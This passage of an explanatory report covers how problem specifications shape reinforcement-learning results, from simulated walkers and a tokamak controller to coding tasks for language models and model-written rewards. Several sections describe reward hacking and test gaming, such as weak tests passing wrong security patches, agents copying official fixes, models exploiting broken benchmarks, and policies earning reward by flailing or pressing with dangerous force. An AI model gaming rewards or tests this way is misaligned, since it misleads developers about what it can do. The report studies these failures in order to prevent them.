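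Learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and the specification also affects how far short they fall. *Learning to Locomote* measured this on simulated figures that had to move forwards. Every run used TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with the same networks, learning rates and discount factor. The researchers changed one part of the environment at a time and averaged ten training runs for each version. They compared torques with target angles as actions, and also varied the starting poses, the observations, how many times each action was repeated, how time limits were handled and the reward for staying upright.

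The clearest numbers come from varying the starting poses. By default, the figures begin every episode in nearly the same pose. In the wider versions, each joint starts at a random angle within some fraction of its range. The table gives scores on the wider starts for agents trained on them and for agents trained on the default starts.

| Figure | Share of joint range used at the start | Trained on these starts | Trained on default starts |
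|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant | 100% | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| Half-cheetah | 100% | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| One-legged hopper | 30% | 1,358 | 761 |
| Two-legged walker | 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| Two-legged walker | 100% | 585 | 10 |

The default walker scores 2,459 from its usual pose, so a test limited to that pose would hide the weakness. But training from a wider range of starts slows learning and lowers the final score for most figures. The half-cheetah loses nothing from narrow training, perhaps because it settles into a similar stable posture from almost any start.

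The reward for staying upright had a large effect too. The researchers gave the walker a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 points for each step without a fall, then scored all the policies without the bonus. The default value, 1, did far better than the others. With no bonus, walking was too hard to discover and the walker got stuck falling forwards. With a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot and never took a step. The best number of action repeats also varied, from one for the walker and the hopper to two for the ant and three or four for a humanoid.

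Most changes to the observations mattered less. Telling the agent which parts of the body touched the ground improved the final score only for the ant, which has six points of contact. Adding the positions of the joints helped the humanoid learn faster but didn't raise its final score. A phase variable, which had been very useful for copying a reference motion, sped up the hopper but had no effect on the half-cheetah.

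The specification can therefore ruin a result or hardly affect it, depending on which part changes. The paper lists its use of one algorithm and fairly simple tasks as limitations. It also started from benchmarks that other people had already adjusted to suit torque control, so many of its changes were departures from a good design. Because it tested only one learner, it can't show whether the specification matters more than the learner. Booth and colleagues varied both and found that how well a reward worked depended heavily on the algorithm.

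### Two specifications from real equipment

Simulated walkers are easy to experiment on, but for real equipment the evidence comes mainly from the designers' written accounts. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne used for fusion research. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a hot, electrically charged gas (a plasma) inside a ring-shaped vessel, and the controller must keep the plasma in a chosen position and shape. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons. These balloons can't steer sideways, so they move up or down to find a wind that blows in a useful direction.

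Google later released an open version of the balloon problem, announced in *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022). The balloon column below describes that version.

| Part | Tokamak | Balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local field, 19 coil currents, the difference in current between two coils, and the current targets | Estimated wind at each altitude within reach, and the balloon's own state |
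| Actions | A voltage for each of 19 coils | Up, down or stay |
| Decision interval | 0.1 milliseconds | 3 minutes |
| Reward | A score from 0 to 1 for meeting the targets, scaled so that a perfect second earns 100; a large penalty for breaking a limit | 1 within 50 km of the station, less with distance outside it, and an adjustment for power use |
| Episode ending | Usually 1 second, or a broken limit | 2 days, or a critical failure |
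| Simulator | A physical model of the plasma, coils and vessel | A physical model of the balloon, in winds based on historical weather data with added noise |

Expert knowledge shaped nearly every row for the tokamak. The simulator solves equations for the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, but it doesn't model how heat and current spread through the plasma. Degrave and colleagues represented the missing physics with a few parameters, took plausible ranges for them from earlier experiments, and drew new values for every episode. The controller never observes these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. The designers also gave the simulated sensors and power supplies the delays and errors they had measured on the real ones.

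The reward combines several objectives, such as the plasma's current and the position of its boundary. A function turns the error in each objective into a score between 0 and 1, shaped so that even a very poor controller scores higher when it improves. A second formula combines the scores so that improving the lowest one raises the reward most. For example, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3. Raising the low score by 0.1 lifts the mean to 0.42, while raising the high one by 0.1 lifts it only to 0.32.

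Other reward terms came from experience with the machine. When the current in a coil changes direction, the coil's power supply can stick at zero. The designers lowered the reward for currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero. The designers also ended episodes that entered regions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. A conventional controller still creates the plasma and hands it over to the learned controller at a preset moment, and the simulated episodes start from a reconstruction of the plasma at such a moment.

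The discount factor is 0.99, a common value, but it applies 10,000 times a second. A reward 10 milliseconds away therefore counts for 37% of its value, and one 50 milliseconds away counts for less than 1%. This short horizon may suit the task, since some of the plasmas were unstable on a scale of under a millisecond.

On the real tokamak, without further training, the controller kept the plasma's boundary on target with a typical error of 0.75 centimetres in the basic test. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. For that experiment, the designers mainly changed the starting state and the reward, and made a few simplifications to the simulator. They concede that conventional methods could probably have done the same, but only with a large engineering effort. Much of the human work therefore moved from designing the controller to describing the result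 they wanted.

The learner needed expert design as well. The algorithm, MPO, trains two networks: an actor that chooses the voltages and a critic that estimates future reward. The actor has to finish its calculation within 50 microseconds, but the critic works only during training and can be slower. Degrave and colleagues gave the critic a memory, and with about 718,000 parameters it did better than a critic without memory that had 3.4 million. They say memory helped because the measurements at one moment don't form a Markov state. A choice about the learner therefore made up for a gap in the observations. They also report that varying the plasma parameters was effective, but give no comparison with a controller trained without that variation.

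The observation is the most elaborate part of the balloon problem that people designed. Forecasts of the stratosphere are often wrong, and a balloon can measure only the wind around it. The designers used a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating values between measurements, to correct the forecast with the balloon's readings, and the controller receives the resulting estimate of the winds above and below it. The power term reflects the energy used to change altitude. According to the Balloon Learning Environment documentation, pumping air in to descend uses a lot of energy, while releasing air to ascend uses almost none, so a balloon can't manoeuvre freely all night.

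Bellemare and colleagues measured success by the time a balloon spent within 50 kilometres of its target, but found that controllers improved when the reward continued beyond that distance. Outside the boundary, the reward halves with every further 100 kilometres, so a balloon that has drifted away still gets more reward by moving closer. This added reward can change which policy is best because it isn't potential-based.

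Loon's blog post *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the learned controller with fixed procedures that engineers craft by hand. According to figures that the trade publication AI Business took from the scientific paper, the learned controller stayed in range 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for Loon's hand-built controller, a gain of about 3.5 hours a day. But engineers had crafted the wind estimates, the reward and the simulator. The winds themselves were beyond anyone's control, and Osprey observes in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* that the available winds ultimately limit how well any controller can do.

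### The same balloon with a different controller

In a later experiment, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, 2025) kept most of the balloon problem but replaced the learner with a planner that needs no training. The planner uses equations for the balloon's motion to simulate the next 12 hours, and adjusts its planned sequence of commands to keep the balloon near the station. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan, then makes a new one. The researchers ran the planner and the learned controller on the same 10,000 simulated flights.

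| Measure | Planner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Total reward | 513 | 426 |
| Breaches of the power limit per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per decision | 0.131 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

The planner's balloon spent 24% more time in range than the learned controller's, an extra 1.8 hours a day. The learned controller's 31.8% of time in range isn't comparable with the earlier 55.1%, because the tests differed. The planner is over a hundred times slower, but this hardly matters when decisions are minutes apart.

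This result rules out two ways the specification could be at fault. Both controllers used the same wind estimates, so the estimates were good enough to allow better station-keeping. The planner also earned more of the learned controller's reward, although it was minimising a different cost, so the reward was a reasonable proxy for time in range. Pasetsky and colleagues conclude that either the learned controller's network can't represent a good enough policy, or training stopped short of the best one it could represent. They propose training the same network to imitate the planner, which would show whether it can represent a better policy.

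The planner had an advantage because its designers gave it equations for the balloon's motion, which a learner has to discover through trials. But even with the crudest version of the equations, which held temperature, battery charge and several other quantities constant, the planner did better than the learned controller. The planner could also choose any strength of pumping or venting, while the learned controller had three options, but restricting the finished plans to those options made little difference.

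The same study shows that the planner's information about the wind also affects the result. Pasetsky and colleagues kept the planner fixed and changed the wind data it received. Corrected estimates for the column of air around the balloon worked better than the uncorrected forecast, even though the forecast covered other places and later times. Combining the two worked slightly better still. When the researchers made the forecast errors more than about three times as large as usual, the planner no longer outperformed the learned controller. The planner uses the wind estimates as given, whereas the learned controller's designers had capped the wind speeds in its inputs. That choice of observation may have made the learned controller more robust to the errors.

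### Learners that needed less help

Programs that play games provide the best evidence that progress can come from the learner. AlphaGo, from Silver, Huang and colleagues' *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), began by imitating human players. Its successors AlphaGo Zero (2017) and AlphaZero (2018) learned entirely from games against themselves and played better. MuZero, from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues' *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), then matched AlphaZero without using the rules of the game to plan ahead. Instead, it learned to predict those consequences of a move that matter for planning.

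Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) as a learner that handles more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters, the settings that designers normally tune for each task. It also learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations.

| System | Human help it did without | What people still supplied |
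|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Hand-written rules for judging positions | About 30 million positions from human games, hand-designed features of the board, the rules, and a reward for winning |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Human games and most of the hand-designed features | The rules for use in planning, the encoding of boards and moves, and the reward |
| MuZero | The rules for use in planning | A program that applies the rules in actual play and lists the legal moves, the encoding of observations and actions, and the reward |
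| DreamerV3 | Tuning the learner's settings for each task | Each task's observations, actions, reward, action repeats and episode endings |

*A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2021) points out that AlphaZero has the transition and reward functions from the start, which lets it plan ahead. MuZero planned without being given these functions, but it still played in a simulator that enforced the rules and reported the winner. For Atari games, people also chose to repeat each action four times and to set γ to 0.997.

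These designers mostly removed help for the learner, such as human games and rules for planning, which aren't part of the specification. AlphaGo's hand-designed features were part of it, because they belonged to the observation, and later systems did better without them. The designers kept the rest of the specification. It was easy to overlook in Go because the game already defines the legal moves, the end of play and the winner.

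Minecraft has no such ready-made objective, so the designers had to write one. DreamerV3 received a point for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe, plus small rewards and penalties for changes in health. Crafting an item took a single action, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game because an agent that explores at random rarely holds a button down long enough. The milestones amount to an outline of the solution. But DreamerV3 also did well, without retuning, on many other tasks whose specifications came from existing benchmarks, and the learner deserves the credit for that.

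If a learner can keep the same settings for a new task, nearly all the work a person does for that task is specification.

### Why the credit doesn't divide

It would be convenient to say that the specification contributes, for example, 60% of a result and the learner 40%. The corridor robot shows why such a figure may not exist. A robot that observes only its cell number and has no memory is left tossing coins, but the designer can add the carrying bit or choose a learner with a memory. If training succeeds, the delivery rates are:

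| | Learner without memory | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cell number only | 43% | 100% |
| Cell number and carrying bit | 100% | 100% |

Either change alone adds 57 percentage points, and both together also add 57, so the whole gain appears to come from whichever change the designer makes first. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the tokamak's critic, since better measurements might have made its memory less useful.

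A better learner can make the result worse. With the faulty bonus at cell 1, a weak learner that never discovers the loop may still deliver some parcels, while a perfect one delivers none. The learner's contribution is negative in this case, but it becomes positive once the designer corrects the reward.

Research papers mostly present the specification that worked and leave out the failed attempts before it. If nearly all published projects have a workable specification, the differences between their results will come largely from their learners, and readers will underestimate how much the specification matters. Readers may overestimate it when a project fails and its team blames the specification without testing another one.

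Few applied projects test how much their results depend on the specification. Cai and colleagues reviewed reinforcement learning for databases and other data systems, and found that many papers neither justify their MDP convincingly nor measure what happens when part of it changes. The amount of computation required is a likely reason. A proper comparison would train several learners on each of several specifications, tune every combination with the same effort, and judge them all by the same success measure. Four specifications, four learners and ten random seeds make 160 training runs. A tokamak controller typically took one to three days to train, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, so at two days each, the 160 runs would take 320 days one after another. Cai and colleagues call automating MDP formulation an open problem, and a program that searched for good formulations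 by trial would have to run many of the same comparisons.

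## Building training tasks for language models

AI companies use reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Several parts of the problem specification are now standard, so most of the work on a new task goes into the instructions, the starting files and the grader, which is the program or model that scores each attempt.

### Text generation as an MDP

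A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to treat this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition just adds that token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?", a model that writes "102" and stops gets a reward of 1 at the end and 0 for every token before it.

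The Markov property holds automatically, because the state contains the whole history. But longer texts need more computation, so some systems replace the older parts of a conversation with a summary. If the summary omits something the model needs later, the property no longer holds, as with the corridor robot that can't tell whether it is carrying the parcel.

The set of actions is very large. Meta's Llama 3 chooses from about 128,000 tokens at every step, and choosing at random would almost never produce a correct sentence, let alone a correct proof. Reinforcement learning works here because the initial training has already produced a policy that writes sensible text. As in the video-game experiments, designers can also remove actions, here by blocking any token that would break a required format.

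Nearly all training systems set the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100. With γ = 0.999, the final reward would count for about 37% of its value after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000. Yang and colleagues note that a discount factor below 1 would encourage shorter answers, but hardly anyone has tried it. Designers mostly control length through the reward instead. ThinkPrune, for example, makes a length limit part of the task by giving zero reward to any response that exceeds it, and tightens the limit as training proceeds.

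### Giving the model tools

A model that uses tools writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a text adventure as its example. The model writes "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, but the rest of the game's map stays hidden, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *AgentRL* (2025) divides the state into the environment's state and the text that the model has read and written. The model chooses its tokens using only that text.

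People who build tasks with tools must also decide whether one action is a single token or a whole command. The environment does nothing until a command is complete, so *AgentRL* treats the whole command as one action, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *Practitioner's Guide* treats each token as an action and assigns each command's reward to the command's last token.

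The designer can give a reward after every command or only at the end. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) counts only the final reward of each attempt. Rewards along the way carry the same risk as the bonus at cell 1. If the designer gives 0.1 points for every command that runs without an error and does not discount rewards, the agent can increase its total by listing the same folder again and again.

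### The parts of a coding task

Coding tasks are in high demand because a program can check the result. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026), in *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, describe how such tasks work, including those in SWE-bench, a well-known collection based on real bugs in open-source projects. In the terms of the corridor problem, a typical task looks like this:

| Part | Choice |
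|---|---|
| Starting state | A copy of the project's files (the repository) from just before its developers fixed a bug |
| Observation | A description of the bug, then the output of each command |
| Actions | Read, search and edit files, run commands, submit the solution |
| Reward | 1 if the hidden tests pass, 0 otherwise |
| Discount factor | 1 |
| Decision interval | One token, or one command |
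| Episode ending | Submission, or a limit on length |

The hidden tests come from the developers' fix. Some failed before the fix and must now pass, and the others passed before it and must still pass. The industry usually calls the permitted actions and the software around them the environment, and the instructions and the grader the task. An imitation spreadsheet program can be used for hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often has only one.

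Builders can extract these tasks from the records of public projects. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench project began with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. A program ran the tests on each candidate before and after the developers' fix, and kept the task only if at least one test failed before the fix and every test passed after it.

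This check shows that the task has a solution and that doing nothing earns no reward. But it runs the tests on only two versions of the program, the original and the developers' own fix, so it can't show how the tests would score the thousands of other programs a model might submit.

### Tests that reward the wrong program

Weak tests let wrong solutions pass. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers gave coding agents 112 real security bugs. One bug made the programming language PHP crash on certain inputs. One patch corrected the logic, as PHP's maintainers had done. Another threw an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches passed PHP's existing tests, and only the test that the maintainers had written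 for the fix distinguished them.

Many benchmarks for security patches check only whether the crash has stopped. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the patches, a third of those that passed this check failed the maintainers' tests. If the check were used as a training reward, it would reinforce those patches as strongly as the correct ones.

A test can also be too narrow and reject a correct solution. For example, the instructions might ask for a new feature without specifying any names, while the hidden tests look for a class with the name the original developer chose. A model that writes the feature correctly but uses another name fails every test, and training then makes the correct approach less likely. In the Northwestern study, one agent wrote a correct fix and added a test that clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the grader recorded a failure. The maintainers' tests can therefore be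 wrong too, and some of the patches in that failing third may have been acceptable.

The choice of tools can spoil a task even if its tests are sound. One agent with web search found the official fix within its first four tool calls. Another searched the project's full history and copied an earlier related fix almost line for line. A human developer might reasonably do the same, but a model rewarded for it learns to look for answers instead of working them out. Changing only the task's specification can also have a large effect. Telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

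### How common faulty tasks are

The best figures come from a benchmark, a set of tasks used to measure models rather than train them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a replacement called SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation in July, after the company audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

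An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task, and this identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The tasks had four kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, instructions that left out something the tests required, tests that checked too little, and instructions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

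This is OpenAI's own audit of a benchmark on which its models compete, and most of its evidence is about tasks the filter had already flagged. It did not count any faults in the other 445 tasks. Weak tests may be the most likely to be missed, since an attempt that wrongly passes leaves no failure to investigate. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. That range is lower than OpenAI's, but it leaves out weak tests, which make a task too easy.

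The scores suggest that the benchmark was flawed. The leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so by exploiting weak tests, guessing unstated requirements or remembering the official fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

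The 30% fault rate may not hold for training tasks, because AI companies may check their private tasks more carefully, or less. But the cause that OpenAI identifies applies to any task built from a pull request, because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. Faults also do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because they change the model rather than only distorting a score.

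More thorough checking reduces the supply of tasks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the software company Snowflake describes how it started with thousands of code changes for its own benchmark and kept 65. Each had to pass the before-and-after test, 11 automatic checks and a review for ways to cheat, and the engineers who wrote the code validated the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) addresses narrow tests by using an agent that follows experts' recipes to write tests suited to each submitted solution.

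### How hard a task should be

A task with perfect tests can still be useless if it is too hard or too easy for the model. Many training systems use GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. In its simplest form, each attempt receives a weight:

weight = its score − the average score of the group

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing about which approach works.

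For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all get the same score is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| 98% | 85% | 27% |

Kolavi and colleagues say that a group typically has 4 to 16 attempts. At a 2% success rate, most groups of that size contain no successes, so they are wasted. With 64 attempts, most groups contain at least one success, but each group takes eight times as much computation as a group of 8.

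For an early 2026 newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. Several wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. A rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the hardest become learnable as the model improves. The same interviewee suggested dropping tasks once the rate reaches about 70%. The reason must be that the model has less left to gain from them, since at 70%, groups of eight attempts still contain both successes and failures 94% of the time and so provide a training signal.

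Weak tests do the most harm on hard tasks. Suppose a model cheats successfully on 1% of its attempts. If it solves the task honestly on 50% of attempts, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are cheats, but that share rises to a third if it solves the task honestly on only 2%. When a cheat is the only success in a group of 64 attempts, it gets a weight of 0.98, while every honest failure gets a negative weight.

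Because difficulty varies by model, a good specification also depends on the learner, much as tuned rewards did in Booth and colleagues' experiments. One model may solve a task in 2% of attempts and its successor in 70%, so someone has to keep supplying harder tasks.

### What the tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, with a few complex software tasks at $20,000. An environment that imitates a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like the messaging service Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. These are rough figures from a small group that includes sellers.

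Interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. One founder said that checking whether a grader can be hacked takes "many many iterations". The main bottleneck was quality control. Another founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were just using language models to do the work.

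Poor tasks waste computation as well as the purchase price. Mechanize, a company that sells tasks, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, and argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that AI companies should buy fewer and better ones. By its estimate, a $200 task costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If every expensive task is sound and faulty tasks are merely useless, cheap tasks are better value as long as more than 59% of them are as good as the expensive ones. The case for expensive tasks is stronger if faulty tasks do harm, as tasks that reward cheating do.

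Later figures cover whole companies, which also sell other kinds of training data. In September 2026, Snorkel AI reported annualised revenue above $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Human labour is still the largest expense in this business. Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test models, earned $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays those experts about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

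### Who does the work

Engineers build the environments, but people in the relevant profession often create the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe finance professionals, doctors and lawyers who write tasks, reference solutions and the rubrics (lists of criteria) that graders use to score answers. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for this work than machine learning expertise. Others wanted people who know how customers use a product, or who use current models heavily enough to tell which tasks are hard for the models.

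Building training tasks for robotics requires a different mix of work from building them for language models. The tokamak team had to know its machine's hardware well enough to simulate it. A language model's observations and actions are already text, and a coding task can run the real software, so there is no gap between simulator and world. Imitation websites do have such a gap, and one researcher complained that many are too buggy to be useful. But the tokamak team could focus on one machine, while language-model tasks need thousands of separate instructions and graders, each of which can fail in its own way.

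Snorkel AI's experts still devise the tasks and rubrics, but the company now uses its models for much of the quality control. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects all useful training data to involve some human input "in the foreseeable future", though his company sells that input. Other developers already use language models to generate tasks.

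## Language models that write the specification

A language model can take over much of the trial and error in reward design. It writes a reward as a short program, a learning algorithm trains an agent on that reward, and the language model revises the program based on the results. Newer systems also use language models to define the observations, the actions and the conditions that end an episode, or to adjust the tasks a model trains on.

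### Reward design as a search

In symbols, the reward design problem that these systems try to solve is

R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(A_M(R))]

M is the environment, A the learner and F the fitness function, so A_M(R) is the policy the learner produces when trained in M on the reward R. E averages over randomness, since two training runs on the same reward can produce different policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this formulation to work by Singh and colleagues in 2009.

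If F is the delivery rate in the corridor, then with a perfect learner the faulty bonus at cell 1 scores 0 and the plain reward scores 1. But in a corridor of 101 cells, a learner with little training time may never reach the door under the plain reward, in which case only a reward with an added potential scores well. The best reward therefore depends on the learner, as it did in Booth and colleagues' experiments.

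It is easy to forget to average a reward's results over the randomness of training. Suppose that half of all training runs on a reward succeed and half fail. If a program tries eight rewards of this quality and trains once on each, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. But a second training run on a reward that succeeded would still fail half the time.

Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively. They trained an agent under every reward in a small grid of possible values. Later programs evolved reward formulas, which took many training runs, or tuned the weights of terms that people had chosen, which limited what the search could find. Eureka, published by Ma and colleagues in 2023, kept the evolutionary search but had a language model write the rewards. It works in rounds:

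1. The model reads a description of the task and the source code of the environment, without any reward that came with it, and writes a batch of reward programs.
2. A standard learner trains one policy on each reward.
3. Eureka scores each policy by its success at the task and keeps the best reward.
4. The model receives a summary of how each term of that reward changed during training, and writes the next batch as revisions of it.

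In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a simulated robot arm. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never did. The summary then showed how the best reward's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had developed, and the model used it to revise the reward.

### Six methods on the same tasks

Eureka has many successors, but their results are hard to compare because each team used its own tasks, language model and learner. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh therefore built BIRD, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design, which contains versions of 14 published methods. They compared six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks: ten for a robot arm, five simple control problems such as hopping, four in which a robot assists a patient, and two for a humanoid robot. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the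 rewards. Most searches had five rounds with eight rewards each, for a total of 40 training runs, and the researchers repeated each search five or ten times.

REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines their members, did best of the six. It came first on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA did better. RDA uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to judge recordings of each policy. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD, which writes one reward per round, did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect given that it used about a tenth of the training. The ranking applies to the versions in BIRD, some of which had smaller budgets than the originals. REvolve, for example, had three populations instead of thirteen.

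The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied. They used nine tasks and five runs per combination. Only four choices clearly helped:

- judging each policy by the snapshot from training that earned the most under its own reward, not by the final one
- giving the model a summary of the results
- using success at the task as the fitness score
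- showing the model the last four turns of the search.

The choices with no clear benefit included tips on reward engineering, the environment's source code and several elaborate ways of selecting rewards. With only nine tasks, the researchers could easily have missed a real but modest benefit. They used 95% intervals, so if 30 choices were useless, slightly less than one would still appear to help by chance, on average.

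Further rounds brought diminishing returns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. A separate test with Eureka compared generating 16 rewards in a single round with spreading them over several. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks. On the three harder ones, such as inserting a peg, the single round did worst, so feedback helped where the first attempts had not already solved the task.

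The later rewards did not get closer to the human-written benchmark rewards. The researchers measured this with the EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping. This distance is 0 for rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, it fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Closeness to the human-written reward was also almost uncorrelated with the score. This fits the formal problem, which is to find any reward that makes a particular learner succeed.

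Simple improvements to RDA helped a lot. The researchers tried 24 variants on four robot-arm tasks and arrived at a method they call ERA-U, then changed one setting to make ERA-S. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and this order held when they excluded the four tasks used for development. The paper cites earlier studies as showing that model-written rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, but the BIRD comparison included no human designers.

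### Searching without the score

Eureka and most of its successors rank rewards by a score that comes with the benchmark. Someone with a new task may have no such score. RDA and ERA-U don't need one, because a vision-language model looks at twenty frames from a recording of each policy and rates how fully the robot completed the task.

ERA-S and ERA-U differ only in how they rank rewards. ERA-S uses the benchmark's own reward or success signal, and ERA-U uses the model's ratings. ERA-S had the highest average score of all the methods on nine tasks and ERA-U on three, leaving aside one tie between them and one task where every method reached the maximum. The benchmark's signal is therefore useful, but a method can do well without it. ERA-U was not entirely independent of that signal, because the researchers used success rates on the four development tasks to choose its design.

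Ratings work best when success is visible. A picture can show whether a button is down, but not how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm or how fast a stumbling humanoid is moving. RDA's results were less consistent on the patient and humanoid tasks, probably for this reason. ERA-U gives its judge some of the simulator's measurements along with the pictures.

The ratings also become less accurate as policies improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, almost twice the error for weaker policies. A search that relies on these ratings may stop improving once its policies are fairly good, because the model can no longer pick out the best ones. Some errors came from recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the model rated anyway. The researchers noticed the problem when they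 looked at the recordings, and had them redone.

### High scores for bad behaviour

Two of BIRD's authors watched 257 recordings without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, for most recordings, whether it did so in the way they would expect, which they called naturalness. Of the 75 recordings they rated high for completion, 11 (15%) had very low naturalness.

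Results on the humanoid tasks were much worse. Of the 67 humanoid policies that raters judged, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural because the robots flailed their limbs instead of walking or crawling. To check whether the learner was causing this, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The problem was therefore at least partly in the benchmark's reward, which people had written.

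One trained policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. This would cause severe pain. The simulator measured the force, so unlike the naturalness ratings, it doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

Only two people gave ratings, and both helped write the paper, so their ratings are weak evidence for general claims about what people want. They agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). The humanoid result is more reliable because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The underlying problem is that a task description usually states the goal but leaves out most of how to reach it. A stronger search will exploit these omissions more thoroughly unless someone adds the missing requirements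 to the score or the feedback.

### From a reward to a whole specification

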